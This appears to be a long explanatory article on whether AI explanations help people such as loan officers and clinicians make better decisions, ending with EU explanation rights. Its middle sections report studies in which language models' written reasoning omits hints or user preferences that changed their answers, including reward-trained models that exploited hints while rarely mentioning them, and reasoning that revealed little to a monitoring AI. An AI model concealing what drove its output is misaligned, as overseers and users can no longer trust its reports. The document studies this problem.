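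But people may trust an explanation because it appears to contain evidence, even when it doesn't. Gor and colleagues found that players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. The results are also only correlations, and AIs that cite clues may be better in other ways. Teams gave explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of their revisions, and agreement between AIs for 54.8%.

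### Whether people prefer the formats that expose errors

Asking people which explanations are easiest to check would help designers only if people knew the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a language model's solutions to reasoning problems in six formats. Participants tried to find errors the researchers had planted in some of the solutions, and later chose the format they liked best.

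| Format | Preferred by | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

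Plain steps worked best, but more people preferred solutions that began with a plan, even though they located far fewer errors in them. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that best help them verify an answer.

The mismatch is smaller than the percentages suggest. Thirteen people preferred plans and 11 preferred plain steps. Participants also rated plain steps the easiest to understand and the most reliable. Each person checked only one solution in each format, and some of those solutions were correct, so the percentages for finding errors depend on few answers. The difference in false alarms between plans and plain steps is about three people. The gap in locating errors is much larger, but the researchers planted errors in the factual questions in only two of the six formats, so the errors may have been easier to find in some formats.

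A bank that wants explanations its officers can check would learn more by planting errors and counting how many the officers find than by asking which format they like.

### Forecasts, which nobody can check

A loan officer can check an applicant's income against a payslip, but no document shows whether the applicant will repay. If explanations help only when users can verify the answer, they should help little with forecasts.

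Existing experiments are consistent with this. Six of the combinations in Fok and Weld's list involved forecasts, such as stock prices, loan repayments or whether a defendant would reoffend. People with explanations did not do better than both people alone and the AI alone in any of the six. In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales swayed screeners most on matters of judgment, where the screeners had little to check.

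The forecasting experiments only weakly support the theory, because nearly all of them used feature attributions, which also failed on tasks whose answer already exists, such as recognising fake reviews. The explanations may have failed because the forecasts were impossible to check, or because feature attributions are poor explanations for any task.

Officers can still check parts of a forecast, including the data behind it, and may recognise a reason that makes no sense. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from something outside the lung. But a wrong forecast can come with a plausible reason, and a bad reason doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong. An applicant may still default even if the officer finds that the model misread their credit record, so the officer has to judge the application from the beginning.

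In the formula for the value of checking, *s* is therefore small for forecasts, but checking can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Suppose 20% of a credit model's recommendations are wrong, each mistake costs £5,000, and 2% of the mistakes come from data errors that the officer can find. Checking saves an average of 0.2 × 0.02 × £5,000, or £20, per recommendation, so it is well worth £1 of the officer's time. But the officer will still miss the other 98% of mistakes.

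The usual definition of appropriate reliance also works poorly for forecasts. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details. The model expects both borrowers to repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the officer should have followed the advice for the borrower who repaid and rejected it for the one who defaulted, though the officer could not have known from the files which would default.

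They would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right. To do this, the officer needs to know how accurate the model's past forecasts were compared with their own, which an explanation of one forecast doesn't show.

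## Whether the explanation is true of the model

A loan officer who can't check a forecast may judge the model's stated reasons instead, which makes sense only if the model actually used them. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and its explanation cites two missed payments, but the recommendation was actually based on the applicant's postcode. The officer, who also worries about missed payments, accepts the recommendation. The applicant would have defaulted, so the decision was right, but the officer now believes that the model weighs missed payments sensibly. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this trust is unwarranted, because the officer would still have it even if the model ignored missed payments. The officer will trust the model in the same way on the next application, where relying on the postcode may produce the wrong recommendation.

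### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. A faithful explanation correctly describes what drove the model's output, while a plausible one convinces its reader. The officer can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but checking faithfulness requires testing the model.

Whether an explanation is true of the model is separate from whether it sounds plausible. LIME's highlights correctly showed that the classifier was detecting snow, and students lost trust in the classifier because snow is an implausible reason to call an animal a wolf. The paragraph that attributed a refusal to a short time in the job sounded sensible but was wrong about the bank's formula.

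### Testing charts and heatmaps

Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Researchers have several tests that reduce this uncertainty.

A common test is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. For the applicant who scored 2 under the bank's original formula, replacing missed payments with the average applicant's value changes the score most, replacing income changes it less, and replacing years in the job doesn't change it at all. A chart that ranked years in the job first would therefore fail the test.

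But the result depends on the replacement values. If the tester set each value to zero instead, the score would move by 6 points for missed payments, 6 for income and 2 for years in the job, so the first two would tie and years in the job would matter after all. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that different versions of such tests can disagree about the same explanation. Researchers can also create artificial data with a known signal and check whether the explanation points to it. This check assumes that the model used the signal, which high accuracy alone does not guarantee.

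In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by replacing an image network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases what the network has learned. A heatmap that describes the network should change greatly, but some barely changed. Those heatmaps depended mostly on the picture, so a radiologist could have seen much the same highlights on a lung scan whether the network's weights were trained or random. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still misdescribe the trained network.

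Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and that practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. For the same applicant, SHAP gives missed payments the most weight while a counterfactual may mention only income, and both are accurate answers to different questions. But an officer who sees only one chart won't know that another method would have put a different reason first. Developers can also design models and explanations so that the explanations mislead.

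### Slipping a hint into the question

A written rationale has no bars or pixels to rank, so researchers test it by planting a cause and looking for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask a language model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
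3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the model's written reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The hint was the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch. If the reasoning gives only chemical grounds for B, it leaves out the main reason for the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that biased prompts swayed models whose explanations never mentioned the bias. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

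Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Text hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
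| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. They come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other scoring system, which counted a hint as acknowledged if certain keywords appeared, gave the professor hint 97.3% instead of 53.9%, moving it from near the bottom of the list to the top. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. No single number here deserves much confidence, but even under the more generous scoring, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 17% of cases overall.

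Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. If a bank shows its officers only the final answer and the reasons given there, they could miss an influence that appeared in the model's reasoning.

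### Preferences buried in a file

A bank's model is more likely to be given an email in which the branch manager hopes a loan goes through than a statement that a Stanford professor favours refusal. After processing the email, it might well recommend approval and cite the applicant's four years in the same job as the reason, without mentioning the email.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 15 open-weight models. They asked the models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's leanings. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. The researchers put it either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool.

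Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side. Some would have done so anyway, although the researchers left out cases where the model already took a firm position without the information. In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to suit the user when the user's preference came through a tool or when the model had to infer it. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

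The researchers then had another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that had followed the user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The question and answer accounted for most of that score. Adding the model's written reasoning improved it by 0.02 at most, and when the preference had come through a tool, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The reasoning therefore revealed little about this kind of influence, even to another AI.

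### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count an incomplete explanation as false. A short text can't report everything that happens in a large network, so a rationale may leave out the hint and still be right about the rest. For cases that had failed the hint test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the model had been using that reasoning.

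The researchers also asked three small models the same question many times. One model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. The models mostly did not mention hints in metadata or visual marks, however often they were asked.

The distinction matters to someone studying how models reason, but much less to a loan officer, who reads one rationale. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, but the officer would still have an 87% chance of reading a rationale that left it out. If the omitted factor changed the decision, the officer will draw the wrong conclusion about what the model would do with another applicant.

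Hint tests are also limited to influences that researchers thought to plant. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary test questions. They prefer to judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the model will do when someone edits the prompt.

In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator suspected that the code's labels, "max" and "min", caused the mistake, since the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. With the labels changed to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts. This result supports the explanation, because changing the labels could have made no difference.

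Karvonen and colleagues ran thousands of such investigations and used them to test three tools that read a network's internal activity. Another AI had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better, though training them to write explanations of that behaviour gave mixed results.

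### What users notice

Unfaithful explanations would do less harm if people could spot them. Baer and colleagues tested whether 200 participants could do so, using an artificial task in which the researchers knew exactly what determined the AI's answer. Participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The AI's answer depended on a small peak or dip that was hard to pick out from the other bumps. A heatmap highlighted where to look, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted 20 more.

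| Overlap between highlight and real signal | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from highlights that were 70% right. The difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. With shifted highlights, people who felt the explanations had helped were no more likely to have understood anything. Even after seeing fully correct highlights, most people couldn't describe the pattern.

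*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of a more familiar task, in which 136 people identified birds. A test beforehand classed 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. They judged 12 photographs alone, then saw an AI's answers, six of which were right. Each answer came with an explanation. Some participants got a written description, and others got the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. Some explanations were incorrect. A description might mention a grey head that the bird didn't have, or at least two of the three photographs might show species the AI hadn't named.

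| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts' accuracy with descriptions | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Non-experts' accuracy with photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Experts' RSR (resisting wrong advice) with photographs | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Non-experts accepted correct advice much less often when the photographs didn't match it. Whether a written description matched the bird made almost no difference, even though the bird was on the screen. A mismatch between pictures seems easier to notice than a false statement in a fluent sentence.

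Surprisingly, incorrect explanations helped the experts. When the AI was wrong, three matching photographs of the wrong species made its answer convincing, while a jumble of species gave the experts a reason to doubt it. An "incorrect" explanation in this experiment is one that doesn't fit the AI's answer, but it may still be faithful to the model. A program chose the photographs by comparing features extracted from the images, so the jumble may have accurately shown that the AI could not tell these birds apart. The experiment shows that people respond to explanations that contradict the answer. It provides little evidence about explanations that agree with the answer but misdescribe the model, which are the ones a loan officer has most reason to worry about.

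Evidence on trust is thin and mixed. In their review of earlier research, Baer and colleagues report that even incorrect explanations raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it in others. Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) varied both an AI's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations in a task about whether to publish tweets. According to Morrison and colleagues, unfaithful explanations affected trust when the AI was right about 75% of the time. People may lose trust when an explanation is obviously nonsense and otherwise not notice the errors, which would reconcile these findings, but nobody has tested this across a range of errors.

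### Judging the answer on its merits

Defenders of written rationales can reply that a rationale doesn't have to describe the model to be useful. A student can follow an argument about a law-exam question and see whether it holds, however the model arrived at its answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct, so an unfaithful rationale is not a reliable warning of a wrong answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept part of this reply in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that written reasoning is not sufficient evidence of how a model works without further checks, but they would keep it because it helps people communicate with models and monitor them.

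The reply works when the user only wants to know whether a particular answer is right and can check the argument. It is weaker for forecasts, because a sound argument can still lead to a wrong prediction. It fails when the user wants to know about the model itself, for example to look for bias.

Suppose the bank's model uses the original formula but has a hidden rule that subtracts 2 points from applicants in one neighbourhood. Two people each earn 30,000, have missed one payment and have spent two years in their jobs. Both should score 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 and get a loan. The one in the penalised neighbourhood scores 2 and is refused, and the rationale lists a modest income and a missed payment. The other gets a loan, and the rationale lists only one missed payment and a steady job. Every statement in both rationales is true of the applicant, so an officer who assessed each one separately, however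 carefully, would find nothing wrong.

The officer could find the penalty by changing the neighbourhood on the refused application and rerunning the model, which would raise the score from 2 to 4 and reverse the decision. But the rationale gives the officer no reason to try this, so they would have to suspect the neighbourhood already. An auditor could make the same change to thousands of past applications without reading the rationales.

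## Whether the results hold for experts at work

Few participants in these experiments make such decisions for a living. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI test real users on their real task. A typical participant judges a few dozen cases for a small fee and never sees the model again, whereas a loan officer knows lending, has to answer for bad loans and may use the same model for years. The officer might catch errors that a novice would miss, but might also be quicker to dismiss good advice.

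### Predicting the AI instead of making the decision

Many experiments give participants a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output or taking a quiz about how it works, instead of asking them to make a decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from these tasks carry over to real decisions.

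The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with an explanation. For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of ingredients the AI had recognised.

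| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made real decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they used it. On the proxy task, people happened to give higher trust ratings to the explanation with which people caught more mistakes in real decisions, but there was no sign that their accuracy on the proxy task differed between the two explanations.

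Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they preferred the explanation that took less thought. When they only had to judge a meal, they could skip the list of ingredients and accept the AI's answer. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers then watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The group was small, but the result is a reason for caution about interviews in which doctors talk through their use of an AI.

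In the real task, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone. But people without AI were right only 46% of the time, so explanations could have produced the gain just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer more often.

Bad explanations can also score well on questionnaires. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias. Raees and Papangelis add that someone may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used subjective measures alongside behavioural ones.

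### What clinicians report

Some of the best evidence on experts comes from medicine. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust.

| Effect of explanations on trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Increase | 5 |
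| No significant effect | 3 |
| Increase or decrease, depending on the explanation | 2 |
| Decrease only | 0 |

Elsewhere in the review, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe one of the three studies in the second row as inconclusive. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. The count also gives every study equal weight, although one surveyed 295 doctors and another only two. The larger survey, in Taiwan, found that doctors who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is a correlation between two opinions, so it has the same weakness as much of the research that Atf and Lewis combined.

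In one study, 41 doctors and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when it explained them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

In another study, researchers gave 223 doctors X-rays with or without markings that explained the AI's advice. The markings had little effect on trust. They significantly improved diagnosis among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, but not among radiologists. The researchers would have missed this benefit if they had measured only trust.

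### A biased model in the hospital

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. Their experiment, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

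Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure how well they did alone. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps plainly showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

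Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, mostly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly, but that "this was surprisingly not the case".

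The result seems to conflict with the hope that explanations help people spot bad models. Students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study noticed that a classifier was detecting snow, but the researchers had asked them how it told the animals apart. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were diagnosing patients, and nobody had asked them to judge the model. Snow is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than a highlighted patch of bone. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

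Clinicians did slightly better with a biased model and a heatmap than with the biased model alone. They should have done worse if the heatmaps had made every prediction more convincing, so the heatmaps don't seem to have persuaded them either. This result fits the view that explanations inform but change little.

The experiment was an online survey, so no patient was at risk. Clinicians treating real patients might look more carefully, but they would also have less time.

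### Eight sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues studied experts on a task closer to their normal work. Sleep scorers read overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals, and mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Eight professional scorers each spent about five and a half hours marking real recordings with an AI's help. Many others declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to disclose their expertise.

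The AI came in two versions. The unexplained version marked likely arousals, while the explained one also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. Scorers used each version either from the start or to review a recording they had already scored alone.

The eight experts rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without them. They had rated their confidence in their own scoring at 8.4. All eight said the explanations were completely understandable and helped them check the AI's suggestions.

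The AI's effect on the scorers' accuracy depends on whose markings of arousals are treated as correct. The scorers agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance, so Kraft and colleagues used two standards. One was a consensus built from all the scorers' unaided markings and the original clinical ones. The other was the clinical markings alone, which came from the same dataset as those used to train the AI.

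| Average F1 score | Consensus | Clinical markings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers after reviewing with AI | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

On average, the AI's help did not change how well scorers matched the consensus. They found more of the real arousals but also marked more false ones. They matched the clinical markings much better with its help, but partly because they had adopted the habits the AI learned in training.

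These averages combine both versions of the AI. Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved scorers' results by about 30% when they reviewed their own work. That figure divides the scorers' F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording, and each condition used a different patient. The AI did worse on the recording with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75), which makes the scorers look better by comparison. The scorers' own F1 averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. When they had the AI from the start, they scored 0.54 with explanations and 0.58 without. With one patient per condition, the experiment can't show how much of either difference came from the explanations.

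One scorer trusted the AI much more than its performance justified. The scorer said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 35% of its marks matched the consensus, and 62% matched the clinical markings. After reviewing two recordings with the AI, the scorer had 99 more marks than before, and only 19 of them matched the consensus.

Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust, but explanations may not have caused it. The scorer had marked far more arousals than anyone else even without AI. In one session with the unexplained version, the same scorer looked only at the stretches the AI had marked and finished in five minutes. The scorer's total count was closer to the clinical one than anyone else's because the AI happened to be unusually accurate on that recording, not because the scorer had recognised its accuracy.

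### Brain scans

A larger trial tested explanations that doctors could check against an image. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (doctors from other fields or medical trainees) looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same trial. Everyone reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and markings on the scan.

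The AI was right on 80% of the scans. When it was right and showed its markings, doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At those odds, a doctor who would get 80% of those scans right alone would get 88% right. Doctors were also more confident with the markings and found them more useful than the prediction alone, but they did not read the scans significantly faster.

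The figure of 1.84 compares explained advice with no advice, so it does not show how much the markings contributed. It also covers only correct advice, which people would have followed more often even if the markings had merely persuaded them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

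Gaube and colleagues report that markings reduced underreliance on the AI and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. This fits the idea that explanations help when users can check them, since a doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. But if the AI misses a bleed, the doctor has no marked spot to check.

They also found that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. The mix of cases may be part of the reason. If an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, doctors have 40 chances to ignore correct advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice.

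### Whether expertise protects people

Experts seem more willing than volunteers to overrule an AI. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals gave their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

In an experiment described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Rationales from a language model made them more confident even when it was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. But the two groups had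 different tasks, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

Other experiments with specialists have found anything from no clear benefit to a modest one. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The last increase was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A follow-up with 76 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations did significantly improve accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone. The improvement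 was no larger for less experienced dermatologists, which counts against the idea that only beginners benefit.

Experts can still be swayed by a persuasive format. MIT Solve's own screeners followed rationales as readily as students did. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists who used a language model did best when it explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar from their own work.

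If experts' main fault is ignoring good advice, a persuasive explanation could help them more than it would help a volunteer who already defers to the AI. But experts are right more often without advice, so they have less to gain from being persuaded.

### Months with the same model

None of these experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary work with an explained model. The sleep scorers spent hours with theirs, and the doctors in the brain-scan trial came back for three sessions. In the review of medical imaging, only eight studies (15.7%) were rated as having a low risk of bias. Some of these were trials of AI in clinical use, but such evidence is scarce.

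The results could change in either direction as experts gain experience with the explanations. Kraft and colleagues found that scorers worked faster once they knew what the explanations looked like. Over several months, a loan officer might learn which patterns in a bar chart tend to accompany a mistake, or might stop reading the charts, as the scorer who finished in five minutes stopped looking at most of the recording.

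AI mistakes are also likely to be rarer at work. Researchers often make an AI wrong in 20% to 40% of cases to get enough wrong advice to measure how people respond. An officer whose model is wrong 5% of the time might read 19 explanations of correct advice for every explanation of wrong advice, and so has much less reason to stay alert. But a mistake usually matters more at work than in an experiment.

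A bank could measure these effects with its own staff. Every week, it could add two old applications with known outcomes to each of 40 officers' queues, including some that the model got wrong, and show explanations to half the officers. After six months, it would have about 2,000 decisions with which to check whether officers with explanations caught more of the model's mistakes, and whether any advantage lasted beyond the first few weeks.

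## Whether the reader makes the decision or is subject to it

A loan officer reads an explanation to decide whether to follow the model's advice. A refused applicant reads one after the bank has decided, so measures such as RAIR and RSR can't show whether it helped the applicant. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, correct a mistake in the file, challenge the decision or find out how to get a loan next time. Information can help with these even if it would not have changed the officer's mind.

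People in different positions may also prefer different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people standing in for patients were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than physicians were.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Its examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People can usually contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

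The leading case on what this phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK her score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company disclosed nothing more. According to the Vienna court that later had to enforce the ruling, the information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

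The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula and the value the company had assigned to each factor. It also included other scores from the year around CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must make clear which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is roughly what a counterfactual does.

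A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", so a plausible but inaccurate account of the model does not satisfy the law. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the assessment that lost CK her contract, not only the favourable score it sent her. But the ruling does not entitle CK to the other scores on the expert's list, so someone in her position who suspects that an explanation is false may need an authority or a court to investigate.

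*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog article, describes two developments that make it harder for a bank to argue that the GDPR right does not apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. An EU directive on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also entitles consumers to an explanation and a review when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of their data.

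### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds another right. *Article 86*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, and the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

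Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give the person a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so it appears to have applied since August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same two dates but does not discuss Article 86.

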